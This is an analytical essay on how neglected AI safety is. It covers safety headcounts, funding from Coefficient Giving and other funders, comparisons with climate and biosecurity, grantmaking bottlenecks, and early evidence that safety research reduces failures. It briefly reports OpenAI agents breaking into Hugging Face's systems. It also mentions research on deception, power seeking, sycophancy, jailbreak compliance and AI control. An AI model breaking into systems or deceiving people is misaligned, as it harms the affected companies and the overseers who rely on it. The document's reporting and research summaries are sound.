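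Lab staff could account for some of it. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made what she called a "rough estimate" of safety staffing at the leading labs. According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had around 200 of them, and xAI reportedly had two or three.

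McAleese's lists contain only 105 people at those labs, including policy staff. Replacing his figure with Olson's would raise his total to nearly 1,400, but Mentat notes that her counting method is undisclosed. A "safety" role could mean researching how to control future systems or removing abusive content from a chatbot, and only the first clearly belongs in a count of work on AI risk.

The size of training programmes also suggests that more than 1,100 people work in the field. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, and several hundred more should finish fellowships in policy and governance. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Other programmes may have lower rates, but even if only half of the 2026 research fellows found safety jobs, the field would gain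 at least 1,000 people.

The organisations McAleese counted could hardly employ that many. Either many of the jobs are elsewhere or many fellows don't get one. Some fellows also complete more than one programme, so there are fewer new people than graduations. Overall, if the count includes lab staff, academics and trainees, "a few thousand" seems closer to the truth than 1,100. The lower figure is a reasonable estimate for the dedicated organisations in 2025.

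### Safety papers at the main conferences

Published papers can help identify people who work on AI safety outside safety organisations. One count used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was classified as AI safety, reliability, fairness or other. About 4.2% of the papers, or 2,328, were classified as AI safety.

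Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999, even though the 2026 NeurIPS papers came too late to be counted.

Most of these papers have no visible link to the organisations McAleese listed or their funders. A second search checked the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a fixed list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, but correcting for that raises the 2026 share only to 17% or 18%.

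So the dedicated organisations are publishing more each year, but work on the subject has grown faster in the rest of machine learning. This supports the academic's criticism of McAleese's list. A typical paper has several authors, so 800 papers without a tracked link could easily involve a few thousand people, though many of them will spend only part of their time on safety.

Whether those people make AI risk less neglected depends on what they are working on. The classification includes topics such as making models harder to trick, which matter to ordinary customers as well as to people worried about catastrophe. The project's creators considered scoring the papers for their relevance to extreme risks but did not, after finding that language models judged it poorly and that human judges sometimes contradicted each other. In 80,000 Hours' terms, some of these papers are direct effort and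 some are indirect, and readers often can't tell which from the abstract.

Counting conference papers also misses a lot of direct effort, because many safety researchers publish reports, preprints and blog posts instead. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users. Yet Redwood Research, one of the best-funded safety organisations, specialises in it.

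### From $9 million to more than $1 billion

Early spending totals were small. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated about $9 million for 2017, but most of that was a forecast because the post was published in February. 80,000 Hours later estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, gave about $40 million to AI safety in 2019. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

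Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder today. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, having committed $352 million in August alone. These totals exclude biosecurity, which received more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

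A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is to receive $68 million over three. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. If such grants count in full in the year Coefficient makes them, $1 billion overstates its grantees' spending in 2026. It may also understate their spending in 2027, because some of the money for that year is already promised.

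Coefficient's public grants database gives different numbers. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a platform that funds safety projects, adds up two of Coefficient's funds and gets $409 million for 2025. One of the two covers global catastrophic risks more generally, which may explain why the total is higher than $351 million. For 2026, the same two funds had about $287 million in public grants by the autumn, but that didn't include the Resolution grant or the one to Redwood. Coefficient's funding therefore appears to have fallen in the database in 2026, when it had probably more than doubled.

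### Other funders, and why the totals overlap

Manifund lists thirteen funders, with an estimate for each. The estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, because several other funders are growing even faster or starting from nothing. These are the largest after Coefficient:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
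| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |

Much of the 2026 column rests on weak evidence. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is Manifund's extrapolation. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of grants. The $200 million for Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, is a target from a hiring page that Longview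 has since removed. Astralis planned to "mobilize" about $100 million and had found more than $60 million of it by August. These three entries make up nearly a third of the $1.85 billion total.

Some entries in the table also include money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants by cause, using the websites of all 89 recipients. About 86% of the $34 million went to AI, so the fund gave closer to $30 million to AI safety that year than the $35 million listed.

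Adding up funders' spending counts some dollars twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Manifund doubts that such overlaps matter much overall, and the visible ones look small next to $1.85 billion. There are also fewer independent donors than funders. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money, is also contributing $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

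The main published counts compare as follows:

| Year | Source | What is counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI Impacts | AI safety spending, partly forecast | about $9 million |
| 2019 | 80,000 Hours | money from effective altruist donors | about $40 million |
| 2020 | Ord | spending on reducing AI risk | $10–50 million |
| 2022 | McAleese | staff of safety organisations | 400 FTEs |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | its own commitments | $168 million |
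| 2025 | McAleese | staff of safety organisations | 1,100 FTEs |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | its own commitments | $351 million |
| 2025 | Manifund | thirteen funders, added up | about $570 million |
| 2025 or later | 80,000 Hours | everyone working on major AI risks | a few thousand people |
| 2026 | Olson, as reported by Mentat | safety staff at four labs | about 373 people |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | its own commitments, expected | over $1 billion |
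| 2026 | Manifund | thirteen funders, expected, added up | about $1.85 billion |

Manifund's totals already include Coefficient's money, and Olson's figure for lab staff overlaps with both McAleese's count and 80,000 Hours' estimate, so adding these rows together would count some money and people more than once.

About 860 of McAleese's 1,100 people worked outside the labs and government bodies that he listed. If philanthropy paid for all of them, $570 million comes to about $660,000 each, which is a lot for a field that includes many small charities and university groups. The figure is high partly because some of the money is for later years and some buys computing power, but the headcount may also have missed many of the people these funders support.

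For Cotton-Barratt's formula, total spending so far matters more than any one year's budget. *Announcing Trace* introduced Manifund's database of AI safety grants. At launch in August 2026, it covered $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders, going back to 2003, and by November the total was $3.5 billion. Some entries are rough estimates, and the total includes part of 2026. Even so, expected giving for 2026 equals more than half of that total. Because spending has risen so recently, using annual spending in place of the total would make AI safety look more crowded than it is.

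### Labs and governments

None of these totals includes AI companies' internal spending on safety, which outsiders have to estimate from team sizes. One estimate from 2023 put it at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That figure is the number of people on the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, multiplied by twice their typical salary to allow for overheads.

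At $400,000 to $600,000 per person, that estimate's figure for the three largest labs, the 373 people in Olson's count would cost roughly $150 million to $220 million a year. The real total could be much higher, since salaries have probably risen and experiments on large models need expensive computing power, or lower if many of the 373 do routine product safety. Either way, the labs are probably among the largest funders of safety research, and a total that covers only philanthropy leaves them out.

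*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares how much of the research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is about safety. OpenAI does better than its reputation suggests and is improving, and DeepMind is improving slightly, but the margins of error overlap or nearly overlap. Publications are also a poor guide to budgets, because labs choose what to publish.

AI companies have started to pay for some outside research too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing power to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia values this commitment at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, but it is useful only to researchers who can use Nvidia's hardware.

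Government money is harder to total because it goes through many channels. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of which came from Coefficient. A newer American programme, AI Forge, offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year of work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Government institutes also employ their own researchers, but Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the US and UK institutes have struggled to keep staff.

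### Forty billion dollars a year?

Far more money may be coming. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes combined, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

The figure comes from an essay that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published in May 2026. She estimated the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. If they give away 10% a year, they will give about $37 billion in the first year.

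Nearly all of this wealth is in shares of Anthropic and OpenAI. The projection depends on both companies completing their planned stock-market listings, the shares holding their value, and the owners giving as much and as quickly as assumed. Ransohoff notes that annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. If valuations instead halved and donors gave away 5% a year, annual giving would be about $9 billion.

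Nobody knows what share would go to AI safety. Five per cent would be about $1.85 billion a year, as much as Manifund's thirteen funders together expect to give in 2026. But the OpenAI Foundation also has programmes for curing diseases and supporting civil society, and many Anthropic employees may prefer other causes.

Redwood Research relied on philanthropic grants, mostly from a Facebook fortune, when it helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TNW points out that if the next generation of grants comes from shares in AI labs, a fall in the labs' value would also cut the budget for examining them. Some funders already try to stay independent of the labs. Astralis, for example, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

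### What limits the field now

Coefficient Giving says the main limit on doing more is now staff time rather than money. In 2025 its technical safety team gave out $140 million with three people investigating grants. It expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, but it often hires fewer people than it wanted in a hiring round. It also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

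In early 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked as grantmakers in AI safety. Manifund estimates that its thirteen funders have about 140 full-time staff, but this includes operations and communications. For example, Manifund counts 75 people at Coefficient as working on AI safety, of whom 43 are on AI-focused grantmaking teams. If 60 grantmakers handled all $1.85 billion, each would be responsible for about $31 million.

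Some people in the field find this explanation hard to believe. One critic named five established organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use, and asked why Coefficient didn't fund them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in part-time evaluators, who decide how to allocate millions of dollars after a month or two. The critic argued that Coefficient could copy this method if it works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

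Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. A grantmaker at Coefficient declined to discuss particular groups but gave reasons why even a well-performing organisation can be short of money. It may want to depend less on a single funder, it may be waiting for a renewal, or it may be able to use more money but not as well as other applicants could. New grantmakers also spend much of their time deciding which new organisations are needed and finding people to found them, which takes far longer than judging an application.

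The reply explains why starting new organisations is slow, but organisations waiting for a renewal already have a track record, and only an administrative queue is holding up their money. Coefficient seems to have accepted part of this criticism. For a typical grant, it now requires active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

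Quick decisions by part-time evaluators also have drawbacks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve such evaluators in its 2026 round and recommended $63 million in grants. The chief executive of the company that runs the process later acknowledged confusion and delays, and said some applications had not gone forward even though evaluators had recommended them. The fund also withdrew one recommendation after learning that the recipient had made public statements the fund found objectionable.

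A lack of money can still limit small projects. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round for projects needing $5,000 to $50,000, and argued that the field lacks the staff and systems to fund such projects well. The round drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 and the round funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no money from it. Another small fund, for research on keeping AI systems open to correction, supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

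The Long-Term Future Fund used to be a major source of small grants. It gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in 2026. BlueDot has taken over some of this work and had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026. A shortage of grantmakers hurts small projects more than large ones, because reviewing a $20,000 application may take a good part of the work needed to review a $2 million one.

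The field is also short of skilled people, mainly experienced ones. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so plenty of people want to enter. New researchers need supervision, but few senior researchers or research managers are available to provide it, so the only juniors organisations hire are those who can already work alone. Operations jobs can attract hundreds of applicants but no suitable one, because a head of operations needs management experience and, in a small organisation, some knowledge of the field. It is less clear whether there are too few founders, because the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

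Experience takes years to acquire, so extra money can't remove this limit quickly, but it can help a little. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to offer higher salaries and buy more computing power, both of which let a research group use a larger budget without many more people. Existing firms could spend billions on advertising and political campaigns, but it would be much harder to know whether that spending lowers the risk.

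These limits affect how a donor or a job-seeker should read the totals. An extra million dollars given to a large funder in 2026 may go unspent until someone has time to decide where it should go, while the same million spread over small applications could fund projects that reviewers have already endorsed. Experienced grantmakers and research managers can put existing money to use, so the field may still be short of them even after its funding has grown several-fold.

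## Neglected compared with what?

People who disagree about whether AI risk is still neglected often agree on how much is being spent but compare it with different things. Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety work in 2026. That is roughly 200 times the estimate for 2017, and on 80,000 Hours' scale the neglectedness score has fallen from about 8 to 3.5. The 2026 total is also about as much as companies and investors put into AI every 28 hours in 2025.

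### AI investment and the people who build AI

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) puts corporate investment in AI at $582 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. Manifund's estimate for AI safety that year was $570 million, a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. But $214 billion of the corporate figure was mergers and acquisitions, which largely transfer existing companies to new owners. The ratio is 600 to 1 for private investment alone, and 300 to 1 for private investment in generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

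Headcount ratios vary just as much. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. The estimate excludes people who only use AI tools in other jobs, so it is smaller than earlier ones. That is about 470 developers for each of McAleese's 1,100 safety staff worldwide, though many of the developers probably never work on the most advanced models. Olson, who wrote that the industry's safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, looked only at four leading labs, which have about 28 other employees for each safety worker.

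These ratios show that AI safety is a low priority for the industry, which could afford to spend more on it. One per cent of corporate investment in 2025 would have been $5.8 billion, ten times what Manifund's funders gave. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for enough investment in safety research to keep pace with capabilities, and a ratio is a reasonable way to check whether that is happening.

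The ratio of capabilities to safety spending doesn't measure how much good an extra dollar of safety spending would do, however. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, kB/z, z is the money already spent on the problem, and capabilities spending doesn't appear. Corporate AI investment grew by 130% in 2025. If safety spending had not changed, the ratio would have more than doubled, but neglectedness would have stayed the same. Similarly, an office tower that cost $500 million might have $50,000 worth of smoke detectors, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. If every room already has a working detector, a second set adds very little.

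Faster capabilities work can change the value of safety work through the other two terms. It may raise that value by making a disaster more likely, which increases B, or lower it by making safety methods obsolete before anyone can use them, which reduces k. The ratio doesn't measure either effect.

### Climate, conservation and aid

In 2023, well-informed people were already suggesting that AI safety might no longer be neglected. In *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, Rockwell (2023) asked the EA Forum for a shared standard of neglectedness. One commenter guessed that the world spends tens of billions of dollars a year on reducing climate risk, and at least as much on ice cream. Climate change would score about 1 for neglectedness at $30 billion a year and 0 at $100 billion.

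The neglectedness score is meant for comparing causes. By these figures, the percentage increase in funding from an extra dollar is 16 to 54 times larger for AI safety than for climate. That doesn't show that the dollar does more good, which also depends on scale and tractability. The comparison is also uneven, because Manifund's $1.85 billion covers only philanthropy and similar funds, while a total for climate would normally include governments.

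Large causes can contain neglected solutions, but it is easy to misjudge which solutions are neglected. In one forum essay, the writer argued that people should rate the neglectedness of solutions instead of problems, and gave the example of rainforest preservation, which only "a lonely few organizations" were working on. A reader who knew the data on climate giving replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. The reader also recalled that conservation philanthropy is larger than all of climate philanthropy, so a search limited to climate groups would miss most of the money for forests.

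In the same discussion, one person called helping the global poor neglected, and another objected that official aid is nearly $200 billion a year. The first person answered that much of that money serves political goals and that the world economy is over $100 trillion. Aid is far more than most causes receive but about 0.2% of world output, so the two could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether to call the cause neglected.

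### When would biosecurity be the better choice?

The commenter who answered Rockwell most precisely compared AI risk with biological risks such as engineered pandemics. The commenter estimated spending on the most serious biological risks at about $1 billion a year, after adjusting for how useful the work was, and asked how much AI safety would have to receive before biosecurity became the better choice.

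Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to scale times tractability, divided by spending. If scale times tractability is ten times higher for AI risk than for biological risk, an extra dollar is worth the same in either cause when AI safety receives ten times as much money as biological risk, or $10 billion a year.

A person choosing a career might switch earlier. At $1 billion a year for each cause, AI safety is ten times as valuable for someone equally good at both. The commenter thought that a "moderate comparative advantage" in biosecurity should already be enough reason to choose it. Making up the difference would take a tenfold advantage, which is more than moderate, although 80,000 Hours' points for personal fit allow for even larger ones. If AI risk is a hundred times better on scale and tractability, the two marks rise to $10 billion and $100 billion.

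AI safety has now passed the lower mark. With $1.85 billion going to AI safety and $1 billion to biosecurity, a tenfold advantage in scale and tractability would make a dollar spent on AI safety do about as much good as $5.40 spent on biosecurity. A donor who believes in the tenfold advantage should still choose AI safety, but a virologist who would be six times as productive in biosecurity as in AI safety should stay in biosecurity.

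The commenter warned that the argument assumes a fixed budget for biosecurity. It also uses annual spending instead of total spending to date, which is about $3.5 billion for AI safety. If biosecurity had received $1 billion a year for ten years, its total would be $10 billion, and a dollar spent on AI safety would be worth about 29 spent on biosecurity instead of 5.4. The tenfold advantage is also a matter of opinion. People can use the calculation to work out what follows from their own view of the two risks, but not to decide which view is right.

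Public attention is a poor substitute for these figures. Another commenter pointed out that pandemics were still neglected even after COVID-19, since Congress rejected the Biden administration's request for a prevention bill. The same commenter said that AI safety had always had a lot of media coverage relative to the number of people working on it.

### The amount a solution would need

Some people call AI risk neglected because the world spends much less on it than a solution would require. One reply to Rockwell compared a non-neglected field to the campaign against climate change or the American defence industry. Governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars, tens of thousands of people would work on strategy and law, many more would build technical parts of the solution, and there would be backup plans. If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion a year, AI safety spending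 in 2026 was about 1% of that.

This standard is relevant to how much the world should spend in total, but a greater need can make a problem a worse use of the next dollar. In Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform model, a higher maximum cost makes the next doubling of spending less likely to solve the problem. If a solution cost exactly $200 billion and funders would never give more than $20 billion, all of their money would be wasted.

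Someone else in the thread wanted to stop calling AI safety neglected once promising solutions were on track to arrive in time. Someone replied that this measures the chance of success, which belongs under tractability.

### All of the stakes, some of the spending

A common mistake is to count the stakes for all of AI risk but the spending only for groups that describe their work as AI safety. One forum commenter found this mistake in the familiar claim that billions go into AI development while very few people work on safety. The commenter argued that the claim leaves out a lot of work on robustness and reliability, as well as regulation and public support, and that it narrows "AI safety" to technical research on catastrophes by people with a particular worldview. The commenter still thought that this research was probably neglected.

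Some invented figures show how much the mistake matters. Suppose that solving AI risk completely would cut the chance of human extinction by 10 percentage points, which scores 16 for scale. One sub-problem receives $10 million a year and accounts for 1% of the risk. The whole safety field receives $1 billion a year and covers 30% of the risk. All work on making AI reliable and secure, including companies' work for their customers, receives $30 billion a year and covers all of the risk. In each case, doubling the spending would solve 10% of the risk covered, which scores 6 for solvability.

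| What is counted (illustrative) | Yearly spending | Neglectedness | Scale of the part covered | Total | Total with the scale of all AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sub-problem | $10 million | 8 | 12 | 26 | 30 |
| The safety field | $1 billion | 4 | 15 | 25 | 26 |
| All reliability and security work | $30 billion | 1 | 16 | 23 | 23 |

When scale and spending cover the same work, the totals differ by only 3 points, which 80,000 Hours would treat as a close call. Scoring the sub-problem's scale as if it covered all of AI risk raises its total to 30 and overstates the effect of extra money a hundredfold. An extra $1 million would increase the sub-problem's budget by 10% and solve about 1% of it, or 0.01% of AI risk. Under the mismatched score, the same $1 million would appear to solve 1% of all AI risk, and at that rate $100 million would solve all of it.

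A donor can correct the mistake in either the scale score, as in the fifth column, or the solvability score. Doubling the sub-problem's budget solves only 0.1% of all AI risk, which scores 2 for solvability, so the total is again 16 + 8 + 2 = 26.

The opposite mistake is to compare the whole $30 billion with the sub-problem's small share of the risk. This makes the sub-problem look too crowded and gives a total of 19, which is 7 points too low. The donor should score the work that the money would pay for.

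The choice of scope affects whether the field seems to be growing. Stanford HAI counts papers on "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy and explainability as well as safety. Their share at the big general conferences has stayed at about 8% since 2019. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a narrower category and found that safety's share of conference papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. The two counts also used different methods (keywords in one, a language model in the other), but both trends can be real.

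### Crowded and empty subfields

An average for the whole field can hide large differences between topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 657 are about interpretability and 457 about alignment training. Multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks when AI systems interact, has 45 papers, and scheming and deception has 34. If funding were proportional to the number of papers, interpretability would receive about 15 times as much as multi-agent safety, a difference of 2.3 points in neglectedness.

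Funding doesn't track the number of papers very closely, though. Redwood Research, for example, has received large grants for work on AI control, a subject with few papers. The paper counts also cover eight years, during which the mix of subfields changed. Adversarial robustness (making models harder to trick) was the largest subfield until interpretability overtook it in 2023, while deception and monitoring grew from almost no papers. A donor would need to check a subfield's grants as well as its papers before calling it neglected.

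### Problems that leaders can't easily see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-time writer on AI safety, suggests that some problems stay neglected because researchers and funders often don't recognize them. Dai calls these problems "illegible", meaning that they are obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot, and calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they know of a serious unsolved problem, but they may well release one with a problem they don't recognize.

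Dai concludes that solving legible problems may do little good or even harm. Dai argues that each solution removes a reason to delay dangerous systems, so they arrive sooner and there is less time to solve the illegible problems. If so, making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it.

Several readers doubted that leaders wait to release an AI system until the problems they understand are solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which the company's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages. If these readers are right, solving a legible problem doesn't speed up release much, so it does less harm than Dai fears. But explaining an illegible problem to leaders would also achieve less, because they might release the system anyway.

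Dai also considers a counterargument attributed to Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. The argument is that researchers may have to learn to align today's models, a legible problem, before they can align far more capable ones. Dai replies that there may be even less legible problems that are safer and more valuable to work on.

These objections don't refute the claim about neglect, because it doesn't depend on how leaders behave. But the claim is hard to check, because nobody can add up spending on problems that funders haven't recognised. Progress on such problems is also hard to recognise, which may make them less tractable.

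### Is political advocacy short of money?

The gap is easier to measure in political work. According to one appeal to donors, research groups already receive hundreds of millions of dollars, more than grantmakers can easily hand out, while advocacy is underfunded. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025. The largest AI safety group allowed to lobby freely spent $310,000.

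This is partly because of tax law. Americans can deduct gifts to an ordinary charity, known as a 501(c)(3), but the law limits how much such a charity can lobby. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby much more, but gifts to it are not deductible. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, cannot pay for political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying groups. The appeal therefore asks individual donors to give up the deduction and make a smaller gift that costs them the same as a larger deductible one.

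The 320-to-1 lobbying ratio doesn't prove that the next dollar is valuable, even if the two sides are competing directly. Suppose each side's influence equals its share of total spending. An extra $1 million would raise the safety group's share by about 1 percentage point against $100 million from industry, but by only half a point against $200 million. More industry spending therefore makes the ratio more lopsided and the extra dollar less useful. Much of the industry's lobbying is also probably about issues other than safety.

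The better argument is that the largest funder can't fill this gap, so a small donor's gift is less likely to replace money that would have come anyway. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors, which include more than lobbying, are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

One reader thought the split between research and advocacy matters more than tax status, because ordinary charities can also do advocacy. The same reader was unsure whether lobbying is the most valuable kind of advocacy. A defender of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, blamed its difficulties partly on hiring mistakes and partly on funders who favoured research and set the bar for advocacy too high.

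### What companies will do anyway

Donations achieve less when they fund work that companies would have done anyway. *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit* argues that lawsuits, fines, investors' worries and the need to keep talented staff do more for safety than ethics does. Its model is cybersecurity, where a large industry grew once breaches became expensive.

Businesses that use AI pay most attention to the failures their customers would notice. A survey in Stanford HAI's report found that 74% of them were worried about inaccurate output and 71% were doing something about it. For autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems, the figures were 44% and 29%, and for risks to national security they were 12% and 6%.

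AI companies have less financial reason than society to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $100 billion, but the company's is at most $5 billion. On financial grounds alone, the company would spend at most a twentieth of what prevention is worth to society.

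In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams tried to predict what companies would leave undone. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of research, and asked whether each type helps a company's reputation, satisfies regulators or makes products more useful. Research on improving human feedback made up 39% of the papers. It began as safety research, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful.

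In 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would neglect three areas. The first was "model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous in order to study them. These could alarm the public, encourage regulation and provide evidence against the company in court. The second was multi-agent safety, because it's often unclear whose system caused a failure. The third was safety by design, which looks for alternatives to current AI methods and is unlikely to improve products soon. None of the 80 papers was mainly about multi-agent safety, although the search didn't cover related work DeepMind had published on cooperation between AI systems.

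Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found a different gap, in research on models after release. They examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies avoid findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation, but commercial motives can't be the whole explanation, since the universities' share was also low. Outside researchers also lack data on how people use the systems.

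Commercial pressure can weaken as well as strengthen a company's safety efforts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a report criticizing the leading developers, though it notes that the institute behind the report has long campaigned on catastrophic risk.

Philanthropic or government money for independent tests of AI models can be valuable even where companies already spend a lot on testing. Companies have good reasons to test their models for dangerous abilities, since passing reassures customers and regulators. But for the same reason, as Delaney and colleagues point out, they may prefer tests that are easy to pass. A hired tester may also go easy on a paying client.

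## Does technical safety research make AI systems safer?

AI risk is tractable only if safety work can reduce it. The results of past research are the obvious evidence, but people use them to support three different claims. The most modest is that research lowers the rate of some failure in tests, such as lying. A stronger claim is that the improvement lasts when people use the model for real work. The claim that matters most for AI risk is that research lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

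Experiments published in 2026 strongly support the modest claim. The evidence from real use is patchy, and the case that safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe still consists mostly of arguments.

### Ten failures in small models

Some of the best evidence on measured failures comes from a study in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, one at a time. The failures included deception, power seeking, privacy violations, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into helping with something harmful).

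Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, chose a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, and the agents could see and build on each other's results. The score on each benchmark was:

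- share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that is honest in 40% of cases before training and 91% afterwards has closed 85% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gives 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

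The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. In all ten cases, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool that tests models in conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

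The comparison with people is weaker evidence. The 28 researchers recruited for the study had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

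They also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the researcher, spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

An earlier experiment had a similar result on a narrower task. Anthropic had nine agents train a chat model without the correct labels, and measured how close its performance came to that of a model trained with them. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents had closed 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

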